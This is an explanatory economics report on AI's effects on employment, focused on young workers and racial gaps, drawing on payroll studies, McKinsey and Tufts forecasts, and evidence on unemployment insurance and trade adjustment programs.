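The strongest evidence that AI is affecting employment concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, a payroll company. The August 2026 version of their study covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms continuously in the records from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers divided occupations into fifths by AI exposure and measured how employment had changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

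Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would be at 110% of their starting level instead of 89%, so the shortfall is

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%.

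Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%, so the 19% shortfall doesn't mean that a fifth of these young people are out of work. The two most exposed fifths of occupations had employed 57% of the group's workers, so an 11% decline there removed about 6% of the group's jobs. Growth in less exposed occupations replaced most of them. Meanwhile, employment of people aged 35 to 40 grew by 11%.

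The shortfall arose because firms hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Official statistics on displaced workers count people who lost jobs, so they would miss most of this change.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the employment declines. Some evidence points to AI, since the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, and the gap between more and less exposed occupations kept growing long after interest rates peaked. But the two groups had already followed somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic.

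Education is a more serious problem. In the sample of firms observed since 2018, youth employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts this to 9.1 points, and adding controls for interest rates and remote work brings it to 8.0. The margin of error on that last figure is about 11 points, so it is compatible with no effect or with one as large as the original estimate. Controlling for education may also remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. A similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree suggests that education isn't the whole explanation.

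Remote work is another possible cause. Fortune (2026) reports an argument that it explains a large share of the rise in youth unemployment. In the payroll data, however, controlling for remote work alone lowers the estimate only from 17.9 to 15.2 points.

The payroll sample may also exaggerate the national employment gaps. It overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and national surveys show smaller gaps. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that the difference between the payroll and survey results is concentrated in education, health care and public administration. Many Black women work in these sectors, so the payroll results may be a poor guide to their prospects.

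If the shortfall in exposed occupations were the same for every racial group, young white and Asian workers would lose a larger share of their jobs because more of them work in those occupations. In Pew's 2022 figures, Black workers were three-quarters as likely as white workers to hold the most exposed jobs. If that ratio also holds for the young, and the shortfall is 19% among young white workers, it would have to be about 25% among young Black workers for both groups to lose the same share of their jobs. A difference of that size is plausible because Black workers have often lost jobs at higher rates than white workers in the same broad occupations, but this time it would have to come from hiring rather than from workers losing jobs they already have.

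### What the null results can rule out

In a March 2026 report for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory looked for a rise in unemployment. Using the government's monthly household survey, they compared the quarter of workers whose jobs Claude covers most with the 30% whose jobs it doesn't measurably cover. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates barely changed after ChatGPT's release.

This result can rule out only a relative rise of about 1 percentage point or more, the smallest the test could detect. If unemployment in the most exposed group had doubled from 3% to 6%, as the national rate doubled in the Great Recession, the test should have found it. But that group is a quarter of the labor force, or about 43 million people. An increase of 0.9 points would put nearly 400,000 of them out of work and might go undetected.

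An increase confined to one racial group would be even easier to miss. Suppose Black workers make up a tenth of the most exposed group. If their unemployment rate rose by 5 percentage points and nobody else's changed, the rate for the whole group would rise by only half a point. The test would miss that increase, even though it would do serious harm to Black workers.

The comparison also misses harm that spreads from exposed jobs to others. If graduates who can't find office work take jobs in shops and warehouses, people without degrees may lose out, and unemployment would rise among workers whose tasks AI can't do. Since Black and Hispanic workers hold more of those jobs, AI could hurt them even if it can't do their work. Unemployment rates also leave out people who stop looking for work, as many Black men did after the surge of Japanese imports.

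Massenkoff and McCrory did find a possible change in hiring. In 2024, the share of 22- to 25-year-olds starting a new job in a highly exposed occupation each month began to fall behind the share starting one in an unexposed occupation. The share entering unexposed occupations stayed at about 2%, while the share entering highly exposed ones dropped by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, hiring into exposed jobs was 14% lower than in 2022, though this result is only just statistically significant. There was no such decline for people over 25. Some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or returned to school.

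These data end before the summer of 2026, when a new class of graduates looked for work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the same household survey to study unemployment that summer among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is normally almost 2 percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They found no spike and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees.

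They then added graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one. This raised the rate by nearly 2 points, but again there was no significant increase in 2026. They did find some evidence that unemployment had risen more in occupations that allow remote work.

These results are compatible with the payroll study. Most of the young people whom firms no longer hire into exposed jobs may be working elsewhere, which would leave unemployment roughly unchanged. The harm would then be to their pay and careers. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Hyman and others that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed, college-educated workers in California.

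### When firms stop hiring

In the payroll records, both hiring and departures have fallen since 2022 across age groups and levels of exposure to AI. Economists call this a "low hire, low fire" labor market. It suits people who already have a secure job but is hard on anyone who needs a new one.

The steady unemployment rate is *e* / (*e* + *x*), where *e* is the monthly rate of job loss and *x* is the monthly rate of job finding. The table uses this formula to show the effect on racial gaps, starting from Couch and Fairlie's rates for 1989–2004 and reducing first *x*, then *e*, by a quarter.

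| | Black men | White men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 7.0% | 3.2% | 3.8 points |
| Unemployed people find work a quarter less often | 9.1% | 4.2% | 4.9 points |
| Job loss also falls by a quarter | 7.0% | 3.2% | 3.8 points |

A slowdown in hiring widens the gap even if employers treat everyone alike, because Black men lose their jobs more often and so need new ones more often. If layoffs fall by the same proportion as hiring, the unemployment rate returns to its original level, but each spell of unemployment lasts longer. The formula leaves out people looking for their first job, who gain nothing from a fall in layoffs, so a group with many young entrants will do worse than the last row suggests.

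CEPR, an economic think tank, saw the Black unemployment rate in November 2025 as an example of the general rule that weak labor markets hit Black workers hardest. The rate was first estimated at 8.3%, up from a low of 4.8% in April 2023. But slower hiring alone doesn't fit the figures well. In the table, it raises both groups' unemployment by roughly the same proportion, about 30%. Between 2024 and 2025, the average Black rate rose by about 16%, from 6.0% to 6.9%, while the average white rate rose by only about 4%. Either hiring slowed more for Black applicants, or something else, such as the federal cuts, was adding to Black job losses.

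Differences in age don't explain the gap either. In October 2026, teenagers made up about 4% of both the Black and the white labor force. The Black population has a larger share of teenagers than the white population, but a smaller share of them work or look for work. Hispanic people have the largest share of teenagers of the three groups, yet Hispanic unemployment fell over the past year and Hispanic women's employment rate rose in 2025. Teenagers are only a rough stand-in for new entrants, many of whom are in their twenties. Still, these figures lend little support to the idea that slow hiring hurt younger racial groups more.

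### Software that screens applicants

AI can also affect who gets rehired when employers use it to sort job applications. They can do this whether or not AI can do the job itself, so it may affect a warehouse worker or home health aide as readily as an accountant. Comparing exposed with unexposed occupations would not detect the effect, because it could occur in both.

Screening software could matter more than an individual manager's prejudice if many employers buy the same product. In a hypothetical case, people apply to five firms, each of which rejects 60% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants at the first stage. If the firms decide independently, all five reject 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of the Black applicants and about 3% of the white applicants. If they all use the same software and it scores a person the same way each time, anyone rejected by one firm is rejected by all five, so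 60% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants are rejected everywhere. The racial gap in the share rejected everywhere grows from about 5 points to 10, although no firm has become more biased.

Hiring software could also narrow racial gaps if it is less biased than the people it replaces. Either way, it would most affect people who have to apply for jobs often, so a group with a higher rate of job loss has more at stake in how it works.

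### Telling the causes apart

To separate AI's effect from a general decline in hiring, researchers would need hiring rates by race, both in jobs exposed to AI and in jobs that are not.

| Change in hiring | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | −20% | −15% | −5 points |
| White applicants | −12% | −7% | −5 points |

Hiring into exposed jobs fell much more for Black applicants than for white applicants, but the first column alone doesn't show whether AI caused that gap. For both groups, hiring fell 5 points more in exposed jobs than in other jobs. Hiring of Black applicants therefore fell more in both kinds of jobs, which would point to a cause such as discrimination or biased screening software. If the difference between exposed and other jobs had been 10 points for Black applicants and 5 for white applicants, AI would be a much more likely cause.

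The household survey is too small to track young workers' hiring into exposed jobs by race. It covers about 60,000 households a month, which would include roughly a dozen Black people aged 22 to 25 who had just started a job highly exposed to AI. Payroll records are large enough, if researchers can link them to workers' race. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* already updates the payroll results every month by experience and AI exposure, and a breakdown by race would be a natural addition.

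Other comparisons could test the remaining explanations. If the retreat from diversity programs reduced Black employment, hiring of Black workers should have fallen at firms that dropped their programs but not at similar firms that kept them. If tariffs caused the losses, the losses should be largest in industries that buy the most imported materials. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't is less reliable, because early adopters may have been growing or shrinking for other reasons. For the federal cuts, researchers could link personnel files to later earnings records to find out how many of the Black women who left government in 2025 found private jobs, how long it took and what those jobs paid.

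## Which groups would lose most under today's forecasts?

Forecasts differ on which racial groups AI will hurt most, mainly because they differ on which jobs it will eliminate. The consulting firm McKinsey expects the heaviest losses in low-paid office, retail and transport jobs, and so projects more harm to Black and Hispanic workers. Researchers at Tufts University expect the heaviest losses among programmers, writers and analysts, which would affect more white and Asian workers. Both forecasts are based on occupation, so they leave out any racial differences in layoffs among people who do the same kind of job.

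### McKinsey's projection to 2035

McKinsey projected in November 2026 that AI and robots would take over a similar share of every group's working hours by 2035, but that more of those automated hours would be displaced for Black and Hispanic workers. EconoTimes' *McKinsey says AI may widen US mobility gaps by race* (2026) explains that McKinsey counts automated hours as displaced if employers then need less labor, and as augmented if workers use the freed time to do other work or produce more. The displaced share of automated hours would be 40% for Black workers, 41% for Hispanic workers, 37% for white workers and 36% for Asian workers.

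Most exposure indexes find much larger racial differences than McKinsey does in how much of workers' jobs AI can do, with Black and Hispanic workers less exposed. McKinsey finds similar shares across racial groups, probably because it includes robots, and physical work takes up 35% of Black workers' hours and 39% of Hispanic workers', compared with 26% of white workers'.

The gap in displacement comes from the kinds of tasks people do. McKinsey assumes that employers will cut labor where tasks are standardized, easy to check and low-stakes. Gioino reports that answering a routine billing question fits that description, but adjusting a patient's medication does not. Black workers hold more than their share of jobs in all six occupations where McKinsey expects demand to fall most steeply. For instance, they hold 37% of mail sorting and processing jobs, where demand would fall by more than half.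 But the occupations with the steepest percentage declines don't necessarily lose the most jobs.

The national model behind these figures comes from *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026). It estimates that automation could remove demand for about 36 million jobs by 2035, while economic growth could create demand for more than 40 million. About 11 million people (range 6 to 16 million), or 7% of workers, would have to change occupation. The added demand for workers is expected to come from an aging population, rising living standards, investment in AI and infrastructure, and new jobs that AI creates. Nobody can yet describe those new jobs, so that part of the estimate is especially uncertain.

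McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI and retraining staff, which gives it a commercial interest in forecasting large but manageable change. That is a reason to look closely at the projection's assumptions, though it doesn't make the projection wrong. One important assumption is that each racial group keeps its present mix of jobs. A forecast made in 2000 with the same assumption would have missed Black workers' move into service jobs after competition from China grew.

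### How a small gap becomes a 20% higher risk

McKinsey projects that Black and Hispanic workers are about 20% more likely than white workers to need a new occupation, although the share displaced is only slightly higher for Black (40%) and Hispanic (41%) workers than for white workers (37%).

The news article *McKinsey* (Estrada, 2026) reports that automation would take over more than half of all US work hours by 2035 and displace about 21% of all hours. These figures are consistent if automation takes over roughly 55% of hours and displaces 38% of those. The middle column below applies the 55% to every group. The last column gives McKinsey's projection of net growth in each group's total hours.

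| | Share of automated hours displaced | Share of all hours displaced | Net growth in hours, 2025–2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 36% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| White | 37% | 20.4% | 3.4% |
| Black | 40% | 22.0% | 2.1% |
| Hispanic | 41% | 22.6% | 1.4% |

The share of hours lost would be 8% higher for Black workers than for white workers. But most people whose work disappears would not have to change occupation, because growth creates other openings in the same line of work. On average, 21% of hours disappear but only 7% of workers have to switch occupations, so growth and other adjustments offset about 14 points. If we subtract 14 points from each group's losses, 6.4% of white workers, 8.0% of Black workers and 8.6% of Hispanic workers would have to switch. The Black figure is about a quarter higher than the white one, and the Hispanic figure about a third higher. Subtracting the same amount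 from each group turns a small difference in gross losses into a larger relative difference in net losses. McKinsey's model works occupation by occupation, so this subtraction doesn't reproduce its 20% exactly.

Differences in pay would also put Black workers at greater risk. *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says* (Gioino, 2026) reports that people in lower-wage jobs are 7.6 times as likely to have to change occupation as people in higher-wage jobs. If 45% of Black workers and 35% of white workers were in the lower-wage group, and race made no difference within each group, Black workers would be 20% more likely than white workers to have to switch.

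The 20% is a relative difference in a fairly small risk. If 7% of all workers have to switch over ten years, roughly 6.6% of white workers and 8% of Black and Hispanic workers would have to, a gap of a little over one percentage point. Pay matters far more than race in this projection.

Workers who have to switch occupations may find it hard. About 14% could move directly into a growing occupation with little retraining and no pay cut. The share is about 10% among people earning less than $38,000 a year and almost 40% in the top wage bracket. *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces* (Catlin, 2026) gives the example of an administrative assistant who becomes a project manager. The assistant already does tasks that make up about 58% of the new job, but many employers ask for a bachelor's degree and a professional certificate. A dishwasher who wants to become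 a home health aide has only about 20% of the skills needed. The new job would also probably pay little, since 92% of healthcare support jobs are in the bottom two-fifths of the wage distribution.

McKinsey expects about 770,000 people a year to move into an entirely different field, 3.6 times the historical average. According to Gioino, about 788,000 a year did so between 2019 and 2022, but that surge was brief, while the one McKinsey forecasts would last a decade.

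### What has changed since 2019

In 2019, before language models could do much office work, McKinsey's *The future of work in black America* ranked the groups in the same order. It projected that automation could displace 21.7% of Asian workers, 22.4% of white workers, 23.1% of Black workers and 25.5% of Hispanic workers by 2030. Among Black workers, the projection was 24.8% for men and 21.6% for women.

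McKinsey wrote that the differences between groups translated into a potential loss of about 132,000 Black jobs. That figure matches the excess over the white rate, since 0.7% of about 19 million Black workers is roughly 132,000. It can't be the total potential loss, because 23.1% of Black workers would be more than 4 million people.

Projected losses for Black workers were 3% higher than for white workers in the 2019 forecast and are 8% higher in the 2026 forecast. For Hispanic workers, the gap fell from 14% to 11%. These changes are too small to read much into, since the 2019 forecast counted jobs and the new one counts hours over a somewhat shorter period.

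The ranking has changed much less than the technology. In 2019 McKinsey named truck drivers, food service workers and office clerks as the people most likely to be affected, and treated business and legal work as resistant to automation. It now expects AI to do a good deal of professional work too, but the ranking has changed little because McKinsey assumes that AI will mostly help professionals rather than replace them. The ranking will not hold if that assumption is wrong.

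In 2023 McKinsey expected that 12 million people would need to change occupation by 2030. It now expects a similar number, 11 million, by 2035. The gap in risk between low-paid and high-paid workers has narrowed, though the figures may define the groups differently. Quartz reported in 2023 that the lowest-paid workers could be up to 14 times as likely to switch as the highest-paid, compared with 7.6 times for lower-wage workers in the latest forecast.

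### If professionals lose their jobs

The Tufts forecast, Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, makes the opposite assumption about professionals. It projects that AI will put 9.3 million US jobs at risk within two to five years, or between 2.7 and 19.5 million depending on how fast employers adopt it. Writers and computer programmers would lose the largest shares of jobs, at 57% and 55%. Transport and warehousing would lose only 2.3%, and hotels and restaurants 0.6%.

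Digital Planet argues that the more AI helps a worker, the fewer workers a firm needs to produce the same output. It assumes a loss of 0.75 jobs for every job's worth of work automated, about twice the share displaced in McKinsey's model. The better assumption depends on how much more customers buy when professional services become cheaper. Digital Planet doesn't count new jobs, so its figures are gross losses and probably overstate the harm to professionals.

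It gives no figures by race. But Asian and white workers are the most likely to hold professional jobs, and Hispanic workers the least likely, so its ranking of occupations implies a ranking of racial groups that is nearly the reverse of McKinsey's.

### The rural South and the technology hubs

The two approaches also differ greatly on where jobs will be lost. In 2019 McKinsey expected location to add to Black workers' disadvantage, because they were underrepresented in five of the six kinds of community where it expected the fastest job growth and overrepresented in the one kind that was already shrinking. That kind includes Greenville, Mississippi, and Orangeburg, South Carolina, where it expected all racial groups to lose jobs. The World Economic Forum (2019) similarly published a forecast that job numbers would stay flat for a decade in many rural counties and fall further in the most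 distressed ones.

McKinsey projected that Black employment could fall while white employment grew in more than 200 counties, largely in the Southeast and Midwest. In Baltimore, Black workers would lose more than 150 jobs for every 100 the city lost overall, while other workers would gain more than 50. McKinsey expected better prospects in Atlanta, Dallas, Houston, Charlotte and Orlando.

Digital Planet's map instead puts Mississippi, Louisiana and Wyoming among the states that would lose the smallest share of jobs. The District of Columbia would lose the largest share, at 11.3%, and San Jose is the most vulnerable big metropolitan area. Mississippi looks safe mainly because it has few of the desk jobs that language models threaten. The map doesn't show whether new jobs will appear there, the main worry in the older forecasts.

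Robots could hurt workers in the rural South even if chatbots don't. According to EconoTimes, rural workers spend 34% of their hours on physical tasks, compared with 28% for urban workers. Mississippi and the District of Columbia both have large Black populations, so maps of exposure to robots or chatbots can't be used to forecast job losses by race without data on who holds the threatened jobs in each place.

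### Who could cope with losing a job

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, ask how well workers could get through losing a job to AI. Their adaptive capacity index covers 356 occupations that employ 95.9% of the US workforce, and combines savings, age, transferable skills and the density of the local job market.

Savings are the median liquid wealth of people in the occupation, after subtracting unsecured debts and leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles. Age is the share of workers who are 55 or older, which lowers the score. Density measures whether the occupation's workers tend to live in places with many jobs per square mile. Transferability for occupation *i* is

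*T*(*i*) = Σ *L*(*j*) × *sim*(*i*,*j*) × [1 + *g*(*j*)] / Σ *L*(*j*) × [1 + *g*(*j*)]

Here *L* is the number of workers in each possible destination *j*, *sim* is how closely *j*'s skills and activities match those of occupation *i*, and *g* is *j*'s projected growth. Manning and Aguirre put all four measures on a common scale, average them with equal weight, and rank occupations from 0 to 1. A score of 0.75 means the average worker in the occupation has a higher capacity than 75% of US workers.

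Workers in more exposed occupations tend to have more capacity to adapt to job loss, with a correlation of 0.5. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity. Software developers and financial managers, for example, have savings and live near other employers. The 6.1 million workers Brookings singled out as vulnerable, mostly women in clerical work, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity. The remaining 4.5 million are in occupations between the bottom quarter and the median.

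General office clerks, secretaries and medical secretaries make up about 5 million of the 6.1 million. Receptionists score 0.30, just above the bottom quarter. Raising the cutoff to include them would also add three smaller occupations and bring the total to about 7.4 million.

The index doesn't include race, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' job shares for 2025 allow a rough estimate. If the vulnerable occupations have the same racial mix as office support overall, Black, Hispanic and white women are about equally likely to hold them, and Asian women are about a third less likely. But office support also includes postal and customer service jobs, which may have a different racial mix. The National Partnership for Women & Families, using a similar list of vulnerable jobs, found white women more overrepresented than Black women. Black women are therefore probably about as likely as white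 women, or somewhat less likely, to be among the 6.1 million.

The index probably understates racial differences in the ability to cope with losing a job, because it assumes that everyone in an occupation has the same savings. McKinsey cites studies finding that the median white family has more than ten times the wealth of the median Black family. A Black accountant may therefore have much less to live on while looking for work than the index suggests, and some Black workers among the 26.5 million may be less able to cope than their occupation implies.

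The index may also overstate workers' prospects if AI hits many related jobs at once. Suppose a clerk could move into two occupations of equal size, one 90% similar to the clerk's current job and the other 50% similar. The clerk's transferability is 0.70 if neither occupation is growing or shrinking. If the closer one shrinks by half and the other grows by 10%, transferability falls only to about 0.63, even though half the jobs in the closer occupation are gone and other laid-off clerks are competing for the rest. Brookings acknowledges that the evidence behind the index comes mostly from localized job losses, and that the number of available jobs may matter more than workers' characteristics if AI affects whole clusters of occupations.

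### How unequal would layoffs have to be?

A group with a smaller share of its workers in exposed jobs can still lose more work if employers lay off its members more often. Pew found that 20% of white workers and 15% of Black workers hold jobs in the most exposed occupations. Suppose AI eliminates jobs only in those occupations, and employers lay off 10% of the white workers in them. Then 2% of all white workers would lose their jobs. For the same share of all Black workers to lose theirs, employers would have to lay off 13.3% of the Black workers in those occupations.

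| | Share in most exposed jobs | Layoff risk within those jobs, relative to white workers, that would equalize losses |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 24% | 0.83 |
| White | 20% | 1.00 |
| Black | 15% | 1.33 |
| Hispanic | 13% | 1.54 |

The displacement gaps between Black and white workers in the 2010s were close to the break-even point, at 34% for men and 27% for women. But those gaps cover all jobs, and they exist partly because Black workers hold less secure ones. Pew's shares already account for differences in the jobs each group holds, so multiplying them by the full displacement ratio would count those differences twice.

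The mistake can change the answer. Suppose Black workers are 25% more likely to be laid off than white workers in the same kind of job, and also hold more of the jobs where layoffs are common, so their overall displacement rate is 34% higher. Using 1.34 would make Black and white workers' losses from AI appear equal (15 × 1.34 ≈ 20). With the correct ratio, 1.25, Black workers' losses are about 6% lower than white workers'.

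The right ratio for exposed jobs is uncertain. Since the mid-2000s, unequal risks within broad occupations have accounted for most of the gap between Black and white men, which suggests that the ratio for Black men isn't far below 1.34. It was higher in the financial company that Elvira and Zatzick studied in the early 1990s. The layoff rate there was 8% for white employees and about 5 percentage points higher for Black employees in similar positions, which gives a ratio of about 1.6. The same calculation for Hispanic employees gives about 1.3, well below the 1.54 needed to match white workers' rate of loss. These layoff figures come from only one company, but on this evidence Black workers could plausibly lose as many exposed jobs as white workers, relative to their numbers, while Hispanic workers probably would not.

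The same adjustment would make McKinsey's projection more unequal. Its 8% excess in displaced hours for Black workers reflects only which jobs they hold. If they were also 25% more likely to be displaced within those jobs, the excess would be 35% (1.08 × 1.25 = 1.35).

### Four scenarios

The next table shows how the ranking depends on which jobs AI eliminates. Each column assumes that one job in ten disappears in the affected job category. The robotics column covers production, transport and construction, and the last column combines the other three. The job shares are the Bureau of Labor Statistics' averages for 2025, in which the white, Black and Asian figures include Hispanic people. The bottom two rows assume that Black workers are 25% more likely than others to lose their jobs within each job category.

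| Jobs lost per 1,000 workers | Management and professional | Clerical | Robotics | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian men | 59 | 5 | 14 | 79 |
| White men | 40 | 5 | 27 | 72 |
| Black men | 28 | 8 | 32 | 68 |
| Hispanic men | 23 | 6 | 39 | 68 |
| Asian women | 60 | 10 | 5 | 75 |
| White women | 49 | 15 | 7 | 71 |
| Black women | 41 | 16 | 8 | 65 |
| Hispanic women | 33 | 16 | 12 | 60 |
| **Most affected, equal layoff risk** | Asian women and men | Black, Hispanic and white women | Hispanic men | Asian men |
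| Black men, 25% higher risk | 36 | 10 | 40 | 85 |
| Black women, 25% higher risk | 51 | 20 | 10 | 81 |

If AI mainly replaces professionals, Asian workers would lose the most by far, even if Black workers face a higher layoff risk. Clerical job losses would fall on women of every group, though less on Asian women. Robotics would hurt Hispanic men most, though Black men could lose nearly as much or just as much, depending on their layoff risk.

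When all three kinds of work lose jobs at the same rate, the groups' losses are much closer together, and a 25% difference in layoff risk is enough to move Black men from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. The mix of jobs each group holds matters less as losses spread to more kinds of work. If every occupation lost the same share of jobs, job mix wouldn't matter at all, and any racial gap would come from who gets laid off and who finds work again.

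Such different jobs are unlikely to disappear at the same rate, though. If everyone in the same job faced the same layoff risk, Black men would lose more than white men if clerical and physical jobs disappeared at more than about 1.6 times the rate of professional jobs. For Hispanic men, the threshold is about 1.3 times. The thresholds are much higher for women, at about 4 times for Black women and 3 times for Hispanic women, because few women of any group do the physical jobs in the table. McKinsey expects management jobs to grow while office and transport jobs shrink, so its forecast is well past these thresholds.

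The robotics column leaves out cleaning, cooking, care and other service work. If robots also eliminated a tenth of those jobs, the loss would rise from 12 to 41 per 1,000 for Hispanic women and from 8 to 35 for Black women, compared with 26 for white women.

Software will probably affect employment before robots do. McKinsey estimated in 2025 that existing software agents could in theory do tasks that take up 44% of US work hours, and robots 13% (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). Robots also require more capital and infrastructure than software. White and Asian workers could therefore lose more jobs at first if AI replaces professionals rather than clerks. Black and Hispanic workers could lose more later, as robots spread.

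## Did programs for displaced workers narrow racial gaps?

American programs for displaced workers have probably done little to narrow racial gaps, though few evaluations report results by race. Unemployment insurance, the main program, pays Black workers less than white workers after a job loss. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for people who lost jobs to imports, reached only a small share of those workers. Training for specific industries has the best results, and most of its participants were Black or Hispanic, but it has stayed small.

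### How a program can help everyone and widen a gap

What a program adds for the average displaced worker in group *g* depends on three numbers:

average gain of *g* = *q*(*g*) × *t*(*g*) × *b*(*g*)

Here *q* is the share of the group's displaced workers who are eligible, *t* is take-up (the share of eligible people who join), and *b* is the average gain per participant. If the groups are equally eligible, the program narrows the gap among displaced workers only if *t* × *b* is larger for the group that is behind.

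Take an invented retraining program that is open to every displaced worker:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Take-up | 60% | 40% |
| Gain per participant | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Average gain per displaced worker | $3,000 | $2,400 |

All participants gain, Black participants more than white ones, yet the racial gap among displaced workers widens by $600. Black take-up would have to reach 50% just to keep the gap from growing. Someone who studied only participants would wrongly conclude that the program favored Black workers.

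The answer can change again if we count all workers, including those who kept their jobs. Suppose 10% of white workers and 13.4% of Black workers lose their jobs, which matches the 34% difference among men in the 2010s. The program is then worth an average of $300 per white worker and $322 per Black worker. It slightly narrows the gap between the groups because a larger share of Black workers lose their jobs.

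### Unemployment insurance

States run unemployment insurance and set most of its rules. Workers can usually claim benefits if they lost a job through no fault of their own and had earned enough beforehand. *Racial Inequality in Unemployment Insurance Receipt and Take-Up* (Kuka and Stuart, 2021) applied each state's rules to a household survey to estimate who was eligible between 1986 and 2015. Among people aged 25 to 64 who left a job and became unemployed, about 56% of white people and 51% of Black people were likely to be eligible.

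The table covers the first 12 months after eligible people left their jobs, with amounts in 2019 dollars. The middle row is benefits per eligible person divided by take-up.

| | White | Black | Black relative to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-up | 55% | 42% | 0.76 |
| Benefits per recipient | $5,630 | $4,280 | 0.76 |
| Benefits per eligible person | $3,098 | $1,799 | 0.58 |

Eligible Black workers were about a quarter less likely to receive benefits, and those who received them got about a quarter less. Combined, these differences meant that the average eligible Black worker got 42% less. A dollar of benefits may help a Black family more, since it is likely to have less savings, but the dollar would have to help 1.7 times as much to make up the difference.

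The racial gaps in unemployment benefits hardly changed in three decades. They are somewhat larger in the published version of the study, *Racial inequality in unemployment insurance receipt* (Kuka and Stuart, 2025). In that version, Black people who left a job were 30% less likely than white people to receive benefits and received 46% less money.

Black workers also lose jobs more often, about twice as often among the men Couch and Fairlie studied. If Black workers receive 54% as much in benefits per job loss as white workers, then average benefits per worker are about the same for both groups (2 × 0.54 ≈ 1.1), even though Black workers lose jobs twice as often. This comparison is rough because the two studies cover different people and periods.

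Some people may not claim benefits because applying takes effort. Pennsylvania's guide to opening a claim is 48 pages long. Kuka and Stuart found that people with higher past earnings or a union job were more likely to claim, while people in the South were less likely to. In the published version of their paper, 37% of the racial gap in receiving benefits is explained by Black workers earning less and being more likely to live in the South. Unequal treatment by caseworkers and employers, or different beliefs about who qualifies, could explain some of the rest.

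These figures may exaggerate the gap, because many people who receive benefits don't report them in surveys. Claims records avoid this problem. *Racial Inequality in the U.S. Unemployment Insurance System* (Skandalis, Marinescu and Massenkoff 2022) uses government audits of randomly chosen claims from 2002 to 2017, including denied claims. States found 76% of white claimants eligible, compared with 61% of Black claimants. When denied claims are counted as zero, benefits replaced 36% of white claimants' past earnings and 29% of Black claimants', a relative gap of 18.3%.

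To find out why, Skandalis and colleagues first estimated how each state turned a claimant's work history (past earnings, weeks worked and the reason for leaving the job) into benefits. They used only white claimants for this step so that any unequal treatment of Black claimants couldn't distort the estimated rules. They then calculated how much of the racial gap came from differences in work history and how much from living in states with different rules.

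Differences in work history lowered Black claimants' replacement rate by 10.2% relative to white claimants', and differences in state rules lowered it by 8.4%. These two factors explained the whole gap, so there is little sign that officials applied the same rules differently to Black and white claimants. Discrimination could still have affected Black claimants' work histories, for example by lowering their earnings before they lost their jobs.

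Critics foresaw this problem when Congress created the system in 1935. Charles Houston of the NAACP told the Senate that the bill was like a sieve that most Black Americans would fall through. The law excluded farm and domestic workers and gave states wide discretion.

Skandalis and colleagues found that raising benefits would do more good and cost less in states with a larger share of Black claimants. This weakens the argument that some states need strict rules because generous benefits would be especially costly there, for instance by keeping people out of work longer. The researchers suggest relaxing eligibility in the strictest states. *New research shows that differences in state Unemployment Insurance rules cause inequity*, their summary of the study, also proposes higher federal minimum standards.

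Better rules would not help people who never apply. In a working paper, Kuka and Stuart attribute about 80% of the racial gap in receiving benefits to differences in take-up and 20% to differences in eligibility. Strict rules might discourage applications, but Skandalis and colleagues found no sign that they discourage Black workers more than white workers.

More generous benefits don't solve the problem of low take-up. Congress greatly expanded unemployment insurance during the pandemic. *Understanding Disparities in Unemployment Insurance Recipiency* (Forsythe and Yang, 2022) found that the share of eligible workers who reported receiving it rose only from 27% in 2018 to 36% in 2020–21. Racial and ethnic minorities remained less likely to receive it.

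### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance offered free retraining and extended unemployment benefits to workers who could show that they had lost their jobs because of imports. Congress created the program in 1962, but officials approved none of the 26 applications filed in its first six years, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft 2026). Looser rules in 1974 brought in 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981.

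The program then shrank as car and steel plants were closing. Congress cut the payments in 1981 at President Reagan's request. The approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981 and 1982. Black workers were overrepresented in the car industry at the time, so a well-run program might have reduced their relative losses.

The program also reached few of the people who lost jobs to Chinese competition, which eliminated as many as 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006 it covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Congress let the program lapse in 2022, and it now serves only workers who were already approved. The Trump administration has proposed ending it.

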